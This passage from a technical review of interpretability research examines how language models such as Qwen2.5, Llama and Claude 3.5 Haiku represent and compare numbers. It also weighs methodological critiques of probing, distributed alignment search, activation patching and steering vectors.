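Later studies looked for directions in larger models. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) used questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", which require the model to recall the numbers itself. The study applied partial least squares, a regression that looks for directions in the representations that vary with a target quantity. In Llama 3 8B, five such directions predicted birth years, death years and latitudes with an R² above 0.8.

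They then added a multiple of the first direction to the representation of the second name. For birth and death years, this changed the model's yes-or-no answer more often than adding a random direction did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitudes, the advantage was small, perhaps because the model could barely compare latitudes (56% correct with the best prompt). The measure counts any changed answer, whether to "yes" or to "no", so it doesn't show that moving Messi's birth year later pushes the model towards "yes", as it should. The experiment supports the claim that the compared numbers lie on directions, but it doesn't show how the model compares them.

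The correct answer can also be read from a model's representations when the model gets the question wrong. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions in mixed notation, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear classifier applied at the end of the question identified the larger number with 93.5% to 98.9% accuracy, depending on the model. The models' answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and two of the models almost always chose the second number.

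The classifier relied on more than two separately stored sizes. When the researchers used a probe to estimate the logarithm of each number and compared the estimates, the result was no better than guessing for numbers within about 15% of each other. A probe for the logarithm of their ratio, read at the end of the question, did better. In four of the seven models, the yes-or-no classifier was much more reliable than either method for close numbers, so these models had probably carried out the comparison. But Yuchi and colleagues note that probing shows what a model represents, not whether the model uses it, and this limit matters here because the models answered some questions wrong. The gap between the classifier's accuracy and the models' own may be somewhat exaggerated, since the probes read the bare question while the models answered it after a worked example.

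Measurement units make the comparison harder because the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units, the first quantity is larger when

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) > 0.

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, the sum is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that models make most of their mistakes when this sum is close to zero. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the sum explained 69% of the variance in how strongly the model prefers the first quantity over all questions, but only 2% among close cases. Two crude cues, whether the first number is larger and whether the first unit is larger, together explained 82% over all questions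 and 76% among close cases. The model seems to weigh these two signs against each other instead of adding the two differences accurately.

They also used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one subspace for the number difference and another for the unit difference. Patching these two subspaces changed the answers as predicted more often than patching subspaces for the two total quantities. But the researchers set each subspace to 512 dimensions in advance, and even the smallest they tried had 128 dimensions per difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either difference lies on a single direction.

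### How Qwen picks the larger of two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues provide the most complete account so far, because they followed the comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the two numbers to the answer. Each prompt gave the example "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12" and then asked for the maximum of two new numbers. They collected representations for 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, consisting of 1,000 random pairs and their reversals. Qwen writes numbers digit by digit, and the numbers in each pair began with different digits, so the first digit of the answer showed which number it had chosen.

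The computation starts at the position of the first number. In layer 13, the representations of different numbers lie along a curve, but DAS found a single direction u with a strong effect on the answer. The projection on u rises with the number, roughly like its logarithm. When the researchers changed the first number and patched only this projection, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 94%. Patching the whole residual stream at that position gave an IIA of 7%, presumably because it also copied information that interfered with the answer. With 16 training examples, one DAS direction overfit, with an IIA of 100% in training and 69% on new examples, so the researchers used 128. Training u a second time gave almost the same direction (cosine 0.99).

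An attention head in layer 14 then copies the first number to the position of the second. It attends to the first number's position whatever the number is, and writes its size along a new direction, v₁. The second number is already there, along a direction v₂. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, so they are nearly at right angles, whereas u and v₂ are much more closely aligned. The head thus solves the problem of (a + b)u by moving the first number to a different direction before adding it. The relevant part of the representation becomes

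f₁(a)v₁ + f₂(b)v₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are increasing functions.

The patching results trace these steps:

| What the researchers patched | IIA, first number changed | IIA, second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number | 94.0% | not tested |
| v₁, in the head's output | 46.0% | 0% |
| v₁, just before the layer-14 MLP | 71.0% | not tested |
| v₂ | 0% | 79.0% |
| v₁ and v₂, as two separate patches | 67.5% | 88.5% |
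| The plane of v₁ and v₂, before the layer-14 MLP | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Answer direction after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The plane contains only two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, but patching it worked almost as well as patching all of them after layer 14. When the researchers moved the representation to chosen points on the plane, the probability that Qwen names the first number changed mainly with the point's distance from the line where the two numbers are equal. Up to this point, the model has stored the two numbers so that a weighted sum can compare them, as the table of differences requires.

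The threshold comes from the MLP layers. Of the 37,888 neurons in layers 14 and 15, the researchers selected the 12 that ranked among the 20 most influential both when the first number changed and when the second did. Of the six in layer 14, some compare the numbers only within a limited range, and others respond when the numbers fall within a certain range. The six in layer 15 combine these local results and are positive whenever the second number is larger and negative whenever the first is. Patching the plane had much less effect when the researchers held these 12 neurons at their pre-patch values.

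A linear probe can already separate the two possible answers on the plane, so it is not obvious why Qwen needs local comparisons. One reason may be that a single SwiGLU neuron responds smoothly, so it takes several to produce a sharp step over the whole range of numbers.

After layer 15, the answer lies along one direction, with the pairs in two separate groups. This is the best evidence that the result of a comparison can be a single direction, but the last row of the table weakens it a little. The researchers trained this direction on examples in which the first number changed, and it always worked for those. When the second number changed instead, it worked in only about two thirds of cases, even though it should represent the same comparison.

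The patching experiments also leave out the hardest comparisons, because they used only numbers more than 10 apart. Qwen correctly compares every pair of different two-digit numbers, including 41 and 42, but for close numbers it might rely on something finer than two increasing functions, such as the digits. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claims to one operation on ordered quantities in one model, and they claim that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs them. They add that DAS can find shortcuts, although the attention head and the neurons provide evidence that depends less on DAS.

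### Three numbers

One yes-or-no answer can identify the larger of two numbers, but not the largest of three. Qwen seems to compute, at each number after the first, whether that number is the largest so far. For 20, 70 and 50, the answer is yes at 70 and no at 50. The largest is the last number with a yes, or the first number if every answer is no.

At the third number, the model again adds its inputs along different directions, now three, and the steps that follow are mostly the same. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and a single direction after layer 15 stores whether the third number is the largest. A similar direction at the second number's position stores whether that number is larger than the first. At the end of the prompt, an attention head in layer 20 attends to the largest number's position. The representation there uses two dimensions to encode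 which of the three positions holds the largest number, and patching these two dimensions changed the logits as much as patching the whole residual stream.

The evidence is weaker than for pairs. Patches rarely changed the model's final answer, so the researchers measured how far the patches moved the logits. They also don't know how Qwen turns the winning position into the number it outputs. They suggest it may check the yes-or-no answers from the last number backwards.

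### Turning one curve against another

Qwen represents numbers on a curve but uses them as if they lay on lines. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curve itself. When a text has lines of limited width, the model has to predict a line break if the next word won't fit. To do so, it needs to compare the number of characters in the current line with the usual line width, which it infers from earlier lines.

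The model's average representations of the character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, though a linear probe can read the count with an R² of 0.985. It takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in these averages. Removing those six dimensions in an early layer harmed the model's predictions much more where a line break came next than elsewhere. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

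The comparison happens inside attention heads. A head multiplies the current token's representation by one matrix and an earlier position's by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much it attends to that position. In the heads that detect the end of a line, the matrices rotate the curves for character count and line width relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is therefore large when only a few characters are left, whatever the line width. This resembles the score cos(w(a + b − c)) in modular addition, which is also highest when two points on a circle line up.

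Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a line would not be enough. The first is that on a line, a head would multiply the count by the width. The product is 12,000 for 80 characters in a line of 150, but only 6,240 for 78 characters in a line of 80, even though the second line is almost full. This argument doesn't fully hold, because representations can also contain a constant component. For a count i and a width k, the dot product of (i, 1) and (1, −k) is i − k, which rises as the line fills up.

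The second reason, which seems stronger, is precision. Keeping 150 counts clearly apart on a line would require very long vectors for the highest counts. Transformers rescale their vectors before each layer, which would shrink the differences between long vectors that point the same way. A twisting curve keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

Even with the curve, a single head is not precise enough. For example, one head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads that turn the curves by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs gives a clear estimate of how many characters remain.

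### What differs between the tasks?

The model then determines whether the next word fits in the remaining space, using a method much like Qwen's. The number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. When the two vectors are added, a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a place where the line should break scored higher than one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. The geometry therefore makes the two cases easy to separate, but the researchers derived the boundary from average representations and don't report moving representations across it.

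| Comparison | Values compared | Where it happens | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, larger of two numbers | 10 to 99, more than 10 apart when patched | MLP layers, after adding both numbers at one position | Two nearly perpendicular directions |
| Claude, character count and line width | Up to 150 | Attention, between two positions | Two curves turned against each other |
| Claude, remaining characters and next word | 1 to 15 | Late layers, with both quantities at one position | Two nearly perpendicular subspaces |

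Claude uses both methods, so the difference can't simply be one between models. A plausible explanation is that the tasks need different precision. A rough idea of each number is enough to find the maximum of 60 and 10, but a character count that is off by five can put a line break in the wrong place. The comparison with the next word also has to be exact, but it covers only a small range, so a flatter representation can keep the values distinct.

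Another explanation is that the method depends on which part of the network makes the comparison. Attention multiplies two vectors from different positions, which suits turning one curve until it lines up with another. An MLP layer works on a single vector, so it is better suited to taking a difference and applying a threshold. The two explanations are hard to separate because the only comparison made in attention is also the only one that covers a long range with high precision. Patching Qwen's plane for pairs such as 41 and 42 would help separate them, since that comparison needs high precision but presumably still happens in the MLP layers.

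## Does a direction that changes the answer show that the network computes with it?

For most of the positive results so far, researchers found a direction, changed a representation along it, saw the answer change as predicted, and concluded that the network uses this direction in its computation. This inference can fail in several ways, some of which cast more doubt on these results than others.

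### Information that the network never uses

Probes provide even weaker evidence than a direction that changes the answer, because they don't change anything in the network. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a network forms a representation from which a probe can read a property and whether later layers use that representation. A probe tests only the first. In GPT-2, for example, the start years lay in order along a curve, but removing the two directions that contain the curve hardly affected the model's greater-than comparisons.

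A probe can also learn the task by itself. A linear probe on a representation with 4,096 entries has enough weights to fit arbitrary labels for 100 numbers. John Hewitt and Percy Liang therefore proposed control tasks in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and check how much more accurate the probe trained on the real labels is. Passing this check shows that the information is in the representation, but not that any later layer uses it.

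Patching has its own problems as a test of whether a network uses what a probe detects. Defenders of probing usually say that it is only a first step and that patching can then show whether the network uses the result.

### A pathway that is normally inactive

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda describe a small network in which a patch gives the right output through a hidden value the network doesn't normally use. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output always equals x and comes entirely from the third value, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is zero for every input.

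In a run with the input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the projection on the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with the input 5 adds 2 to each of the first two values, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the predicted effect even though the direction doesn't include the third value, which normally carries the input to the output. It works because the direction combines the first value, which differs between the runs, with the second, which affects the output.

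Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2 small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give something away, the model predicts Mary as the recipient. To do this, it tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for this order among the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. The layer's output has only 768 entries, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect it. They also searched for a direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, as intended.

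| What the researchers patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect on the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the heads choosing the name ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

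Removing the part that later layers can't read eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the residual-stream direction's. The researchers also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, which can't contain information about names. They consider the residual stream a safer place to patch because all contributions from earlier layers at a position pass through it, so none can bypass the patch.

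### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a direction the network uses can include some of this variation.

Their counterexample is the third hidden value of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the real pathway. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part shrinks the effect to 20%, so the real pathway would fail the test.

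However, this holds only if the second part isn't rescaled to length one, and patching along a direction normally includes that rescaling. After rescaling, the second part has the full effect and changes the output from 1 to 5. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because its effective part points the same way. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works, so we need evidence from real models.

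Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing almost half of the logit difference with one component is a substantial effect, because several components usually share such a task. Both readings are reasonable, but neither justifies concluding from this patch that the MLP layer stores the order of the names.

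Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues is more convincing about the experiment on facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, than about the experiment on names. In the facts experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training could find a direction that only produces one answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many pairs and testing on new ones. The names experiment did test on new names and sentence templates.

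Both sides accept the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues reproduced it with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70%, compared with 4% for the MLP neurons. This is reassuring for the results on arithmetic and comparison, because the most important patches in those studies were also in the residual stream.

### When a direction does more than the whole representation

The residual-stream direction changed more answers than the whole residual stream did, although the whole stream contains that direction. Researchers often take this as a sign that the direction isolates the relevant information from interference. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) argue in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such a result usually reflects how the researchers trained the direction.

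They prove that if one splits a representation into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the effects sum to that of a full patch, at least approximately for small changes. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the full patch only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. Suppose the two runs differ by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate. A full patch raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the two runs don't differ there. Patching only along the perpendicular direction lowers the output by 0.207.

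If the output depended only on the second coordinate, patching everything would have no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the axes would still raise the output by 0.5. This is the illusion in its pure form. In general, if θ is the angle between the direction in which the runs differ and the direction to which the output responds, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

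½(1 + 1/cos θ).

This is 1.5 for an angle of 60 degrees and about 3.4 for 80 degrees. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction at the last step before the output changed the model's judgement of film reviews 3.0 times as much as patching the whole representation did. The usual DAS training objective favours such directions because it keeps rewarding a more confident answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models.

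In the study of how Qwen compares two numbers, patching one direction at the first number also worked far better than patching the whole residual stream there. That gap alone doesn't show that the direction isolates the number. The attention head and neurons that the researchers traced afterwards are better evidence.

### Enough to change the answer, but needed?

A successful patch shows that changing a direction is enough to change the answer. To find out whether the network needs the direction, researchers have to remove it and see whether the network still answers correctly. But a network can still answer correctly even if it normally uses the direction, because other components may compensate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* cites 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that language models have normally inactive components that take over when researchers disable another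 one. GPT-2 has such backups for the attention heads that copy the name in the task above.

Therefore, if removing a direction has no effect, that doesn't show whether the network computes with it. The recurrent network, for example, still worked without any one of its six frequencies, but failed when all six were removed.

Removing a direction can also make the answers worse even if the network doesn't compute with it, because the removal may put the network in a state that never occurs normally. Replacing the information with an average over many inputs, as in the experiments on adding a constant k, reduces this risk.

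The most convincing studies test both the components thought to do the computation and the remaining ones. Feucht and colleagues disabled the 28 addition neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and, separately, all the other neurons in that layer, which did far less harm. This is good evidence that the model depends on the 28 neurons, but those neurons write to several circles, so the result isn't evidence for a single direction.

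### Adding vectors does not make a network linear

Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that a vector added by a researcher doesn't simply pass through to the end of a transformer. People sometimes defend steering by assuming that it does, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, but if one adds v after layer 10, every later layer receives a different input and adds something different. The final vector therefore doesn't simply change by v, or by any simple function of v.

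Adding the same vector can have opposite effects on the output depending on the starting activation, even in a residual stream with a single entry. Suppose the next layer maps h to h − 2·ReLU(h − 1), so that 0 maps to 0, 1 to 1, and 2 to 0. Adding 1 before this layer raises the output by 1 if h is 0, but lowers it by 1 if h is 1.

Hewitt also points out that a network without additive connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its last vector is a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the last layer and 0 for the others. The description is true of every network, so it can't justify any particular method. He doesn't deny that steering often works. Additive connections may make it easier for training to find functions that preserve added vectors fairly well, but researchers have to show this by experiment for each case.

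This means that an operation that is a constant shift in one layer may not be one in the next. It also explains why adding a vector may work at low strength and fail at high strength. A small addition leaves most neurons on the same side of their thresholds, so the output changes roughly in proportion. In the example, starting from 0, adding 0.5 raises the result by 0.5 and adding 1 raises it by 1, but adding 2 leaves it at 0. Transformers also rescale their vectors before each layer, so when the added vector is very large, little of the information about the input remains.

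### Straight and curved paths

A straight vector can also fail because the representations lie on a curve. Suppose the months are evenly spaced around a circle, and we use the vector from January to February as an "add one month" vector. Adding it twice to January gives a point closest in angle to March, which is right. Adding it three times still gives March instead of April. Adding it six times gives April instead of July, and the point is three times as far from the centre as the months are.

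Drawing a new straight line for each pair of months avoids this error, but the line cuts through the inside of the circle. If two points on a circle of radius r are separated by an angle θ, the midpoint of the line between them lies r(1 − cos(θ/2)) inside the circle. This gap is 10% of the radius for neighbouring days of the week and 78% for Tuesday and Friday, whose midpoint is near the centre, at a similar distance from all seven days. When the angle is small, halving it reduces the gap to about a quarter.

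In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with others about months, letters and ages. They averaged the model's layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To move the model from one answer to another, they replaced its activations with 50 successive points, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages.

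They scored each path by how natural the model's output probabilities remained along it. To do this, they fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model produces without intervention. A path's score is the average distance between the output probabilities along it and the nearest point on this second curve, so lower is better. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if they are identical.

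| Task | Curved path | Straight path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

On average, the curved path was 2.8 times better. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curved path. Probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight path, and near the middle, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues found similar jumps in a model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The car in the predicted frames became blurred halfway along the straight path.

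They also searched for activations that would make the output probabilities follow the second curve. The resulting paths matched the curve through the activations with an R² between 0.47 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The curve through the activations therefore matters for the output and isn't just a convenient way to draw the averages.

The score favours the curved path because that path runs through the averages for the intermediate answers, where natural outputs are expected. Both paths start and end at the same points, so the comparison doesn't test whether one vector could move every day three days forward. Layer 28 also comes well after the layer-18 MLP, where the model adds the numbers, so the experiment concerns how the model represents its answer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature directly in artificial data and reported that the advantage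 of non-linear steering grew as the curvature increased. Straight vectors may therefore be adequate wherever the representations are nearly flat.

### A claim about "add 1" that could turn out false

In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues ask what evidence could count against the linear representation hypothesis. The claim that networks represent all features as directions is easy to refute, since they represent some features as circles. If the claim covers only some features, it is almost impossible to refute, because one can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of them. Evidence from one model also may not apply to the next.

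They conclude that a claim is testable only if it specifies a model, location, feature and dataset. Two of their examples show how much these choices matter. GloVe word vectors were 75% accurate on one analogy test and less than 30% accurate on a larger one. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a piece is black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is reached 99%. Their definition also requires a measure of error and a tolerance, and it separates the claim that a representation exists from the claim that the model uses it.

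A claim about an operation needs the same details, as well as a statement of which form of the single-direction claim it makes. For the strictest form, a constant shift, a testable version of "adding 1 is a direction" might look like this:

| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Location | Residual stream after layer 3, at the token for the first number |
| Operation | Changing the first number from a to a + 1 |
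| Dataset | Prompts of the form "a + b =", with a from 0 to 98 and b from 0 to 99 |
| Estimate | The mean displacement s for 66 randomly chosen values of a |
| Error | The leftover share for the other 33 values, in the model's own coordinates |
| Tolerance | 10% |
| Use | Adding s makes the model answer a + b + 1 in at least 90% of test prompts |

The model reads from left to right, so b can't affect the representation of a, and there are only 99 displacements to measure. With h(a) for the representation of a, the claim about the representation is

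Σ‖h(a + 1) − h(a) − s‖² / Σ‖h(a + 1) − h(a)‖² ≤ 0.10,

where both sums run over the 33 test values. The test of use should include only prompts for which the model normally gets both a + b and a + b + 1 right. Since s is an average and not the result of a search for the largest effect, the training objective can't inflate it.

The tolerance of 10% is a judgement, and 5% or 20% would also be defensible. Choosing it before measuring matters more than the exact value, because a researcher who finds a leftover share of 23% could otherwise decide that 25% is small enough. If the claim about the representation fails but adding s still produces the right answers, the model probably relies on a part of the representation that does move by a fixed amount.

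In the helix formula, adding 1 turns all the circles, so it is probably not a constant shift. Adding 100 to the numbers from 0 to 899, each a single token in Llama, would be a more informative test. If the helix continues unchanged beyond 99, adding 100 should be a pure shift. If the model stores the hundreds digit on its own circle, as Levy and Geva's probes suggest, adding 100 turns that circle by 36 degrees, and a constant shift should leave a clear error.
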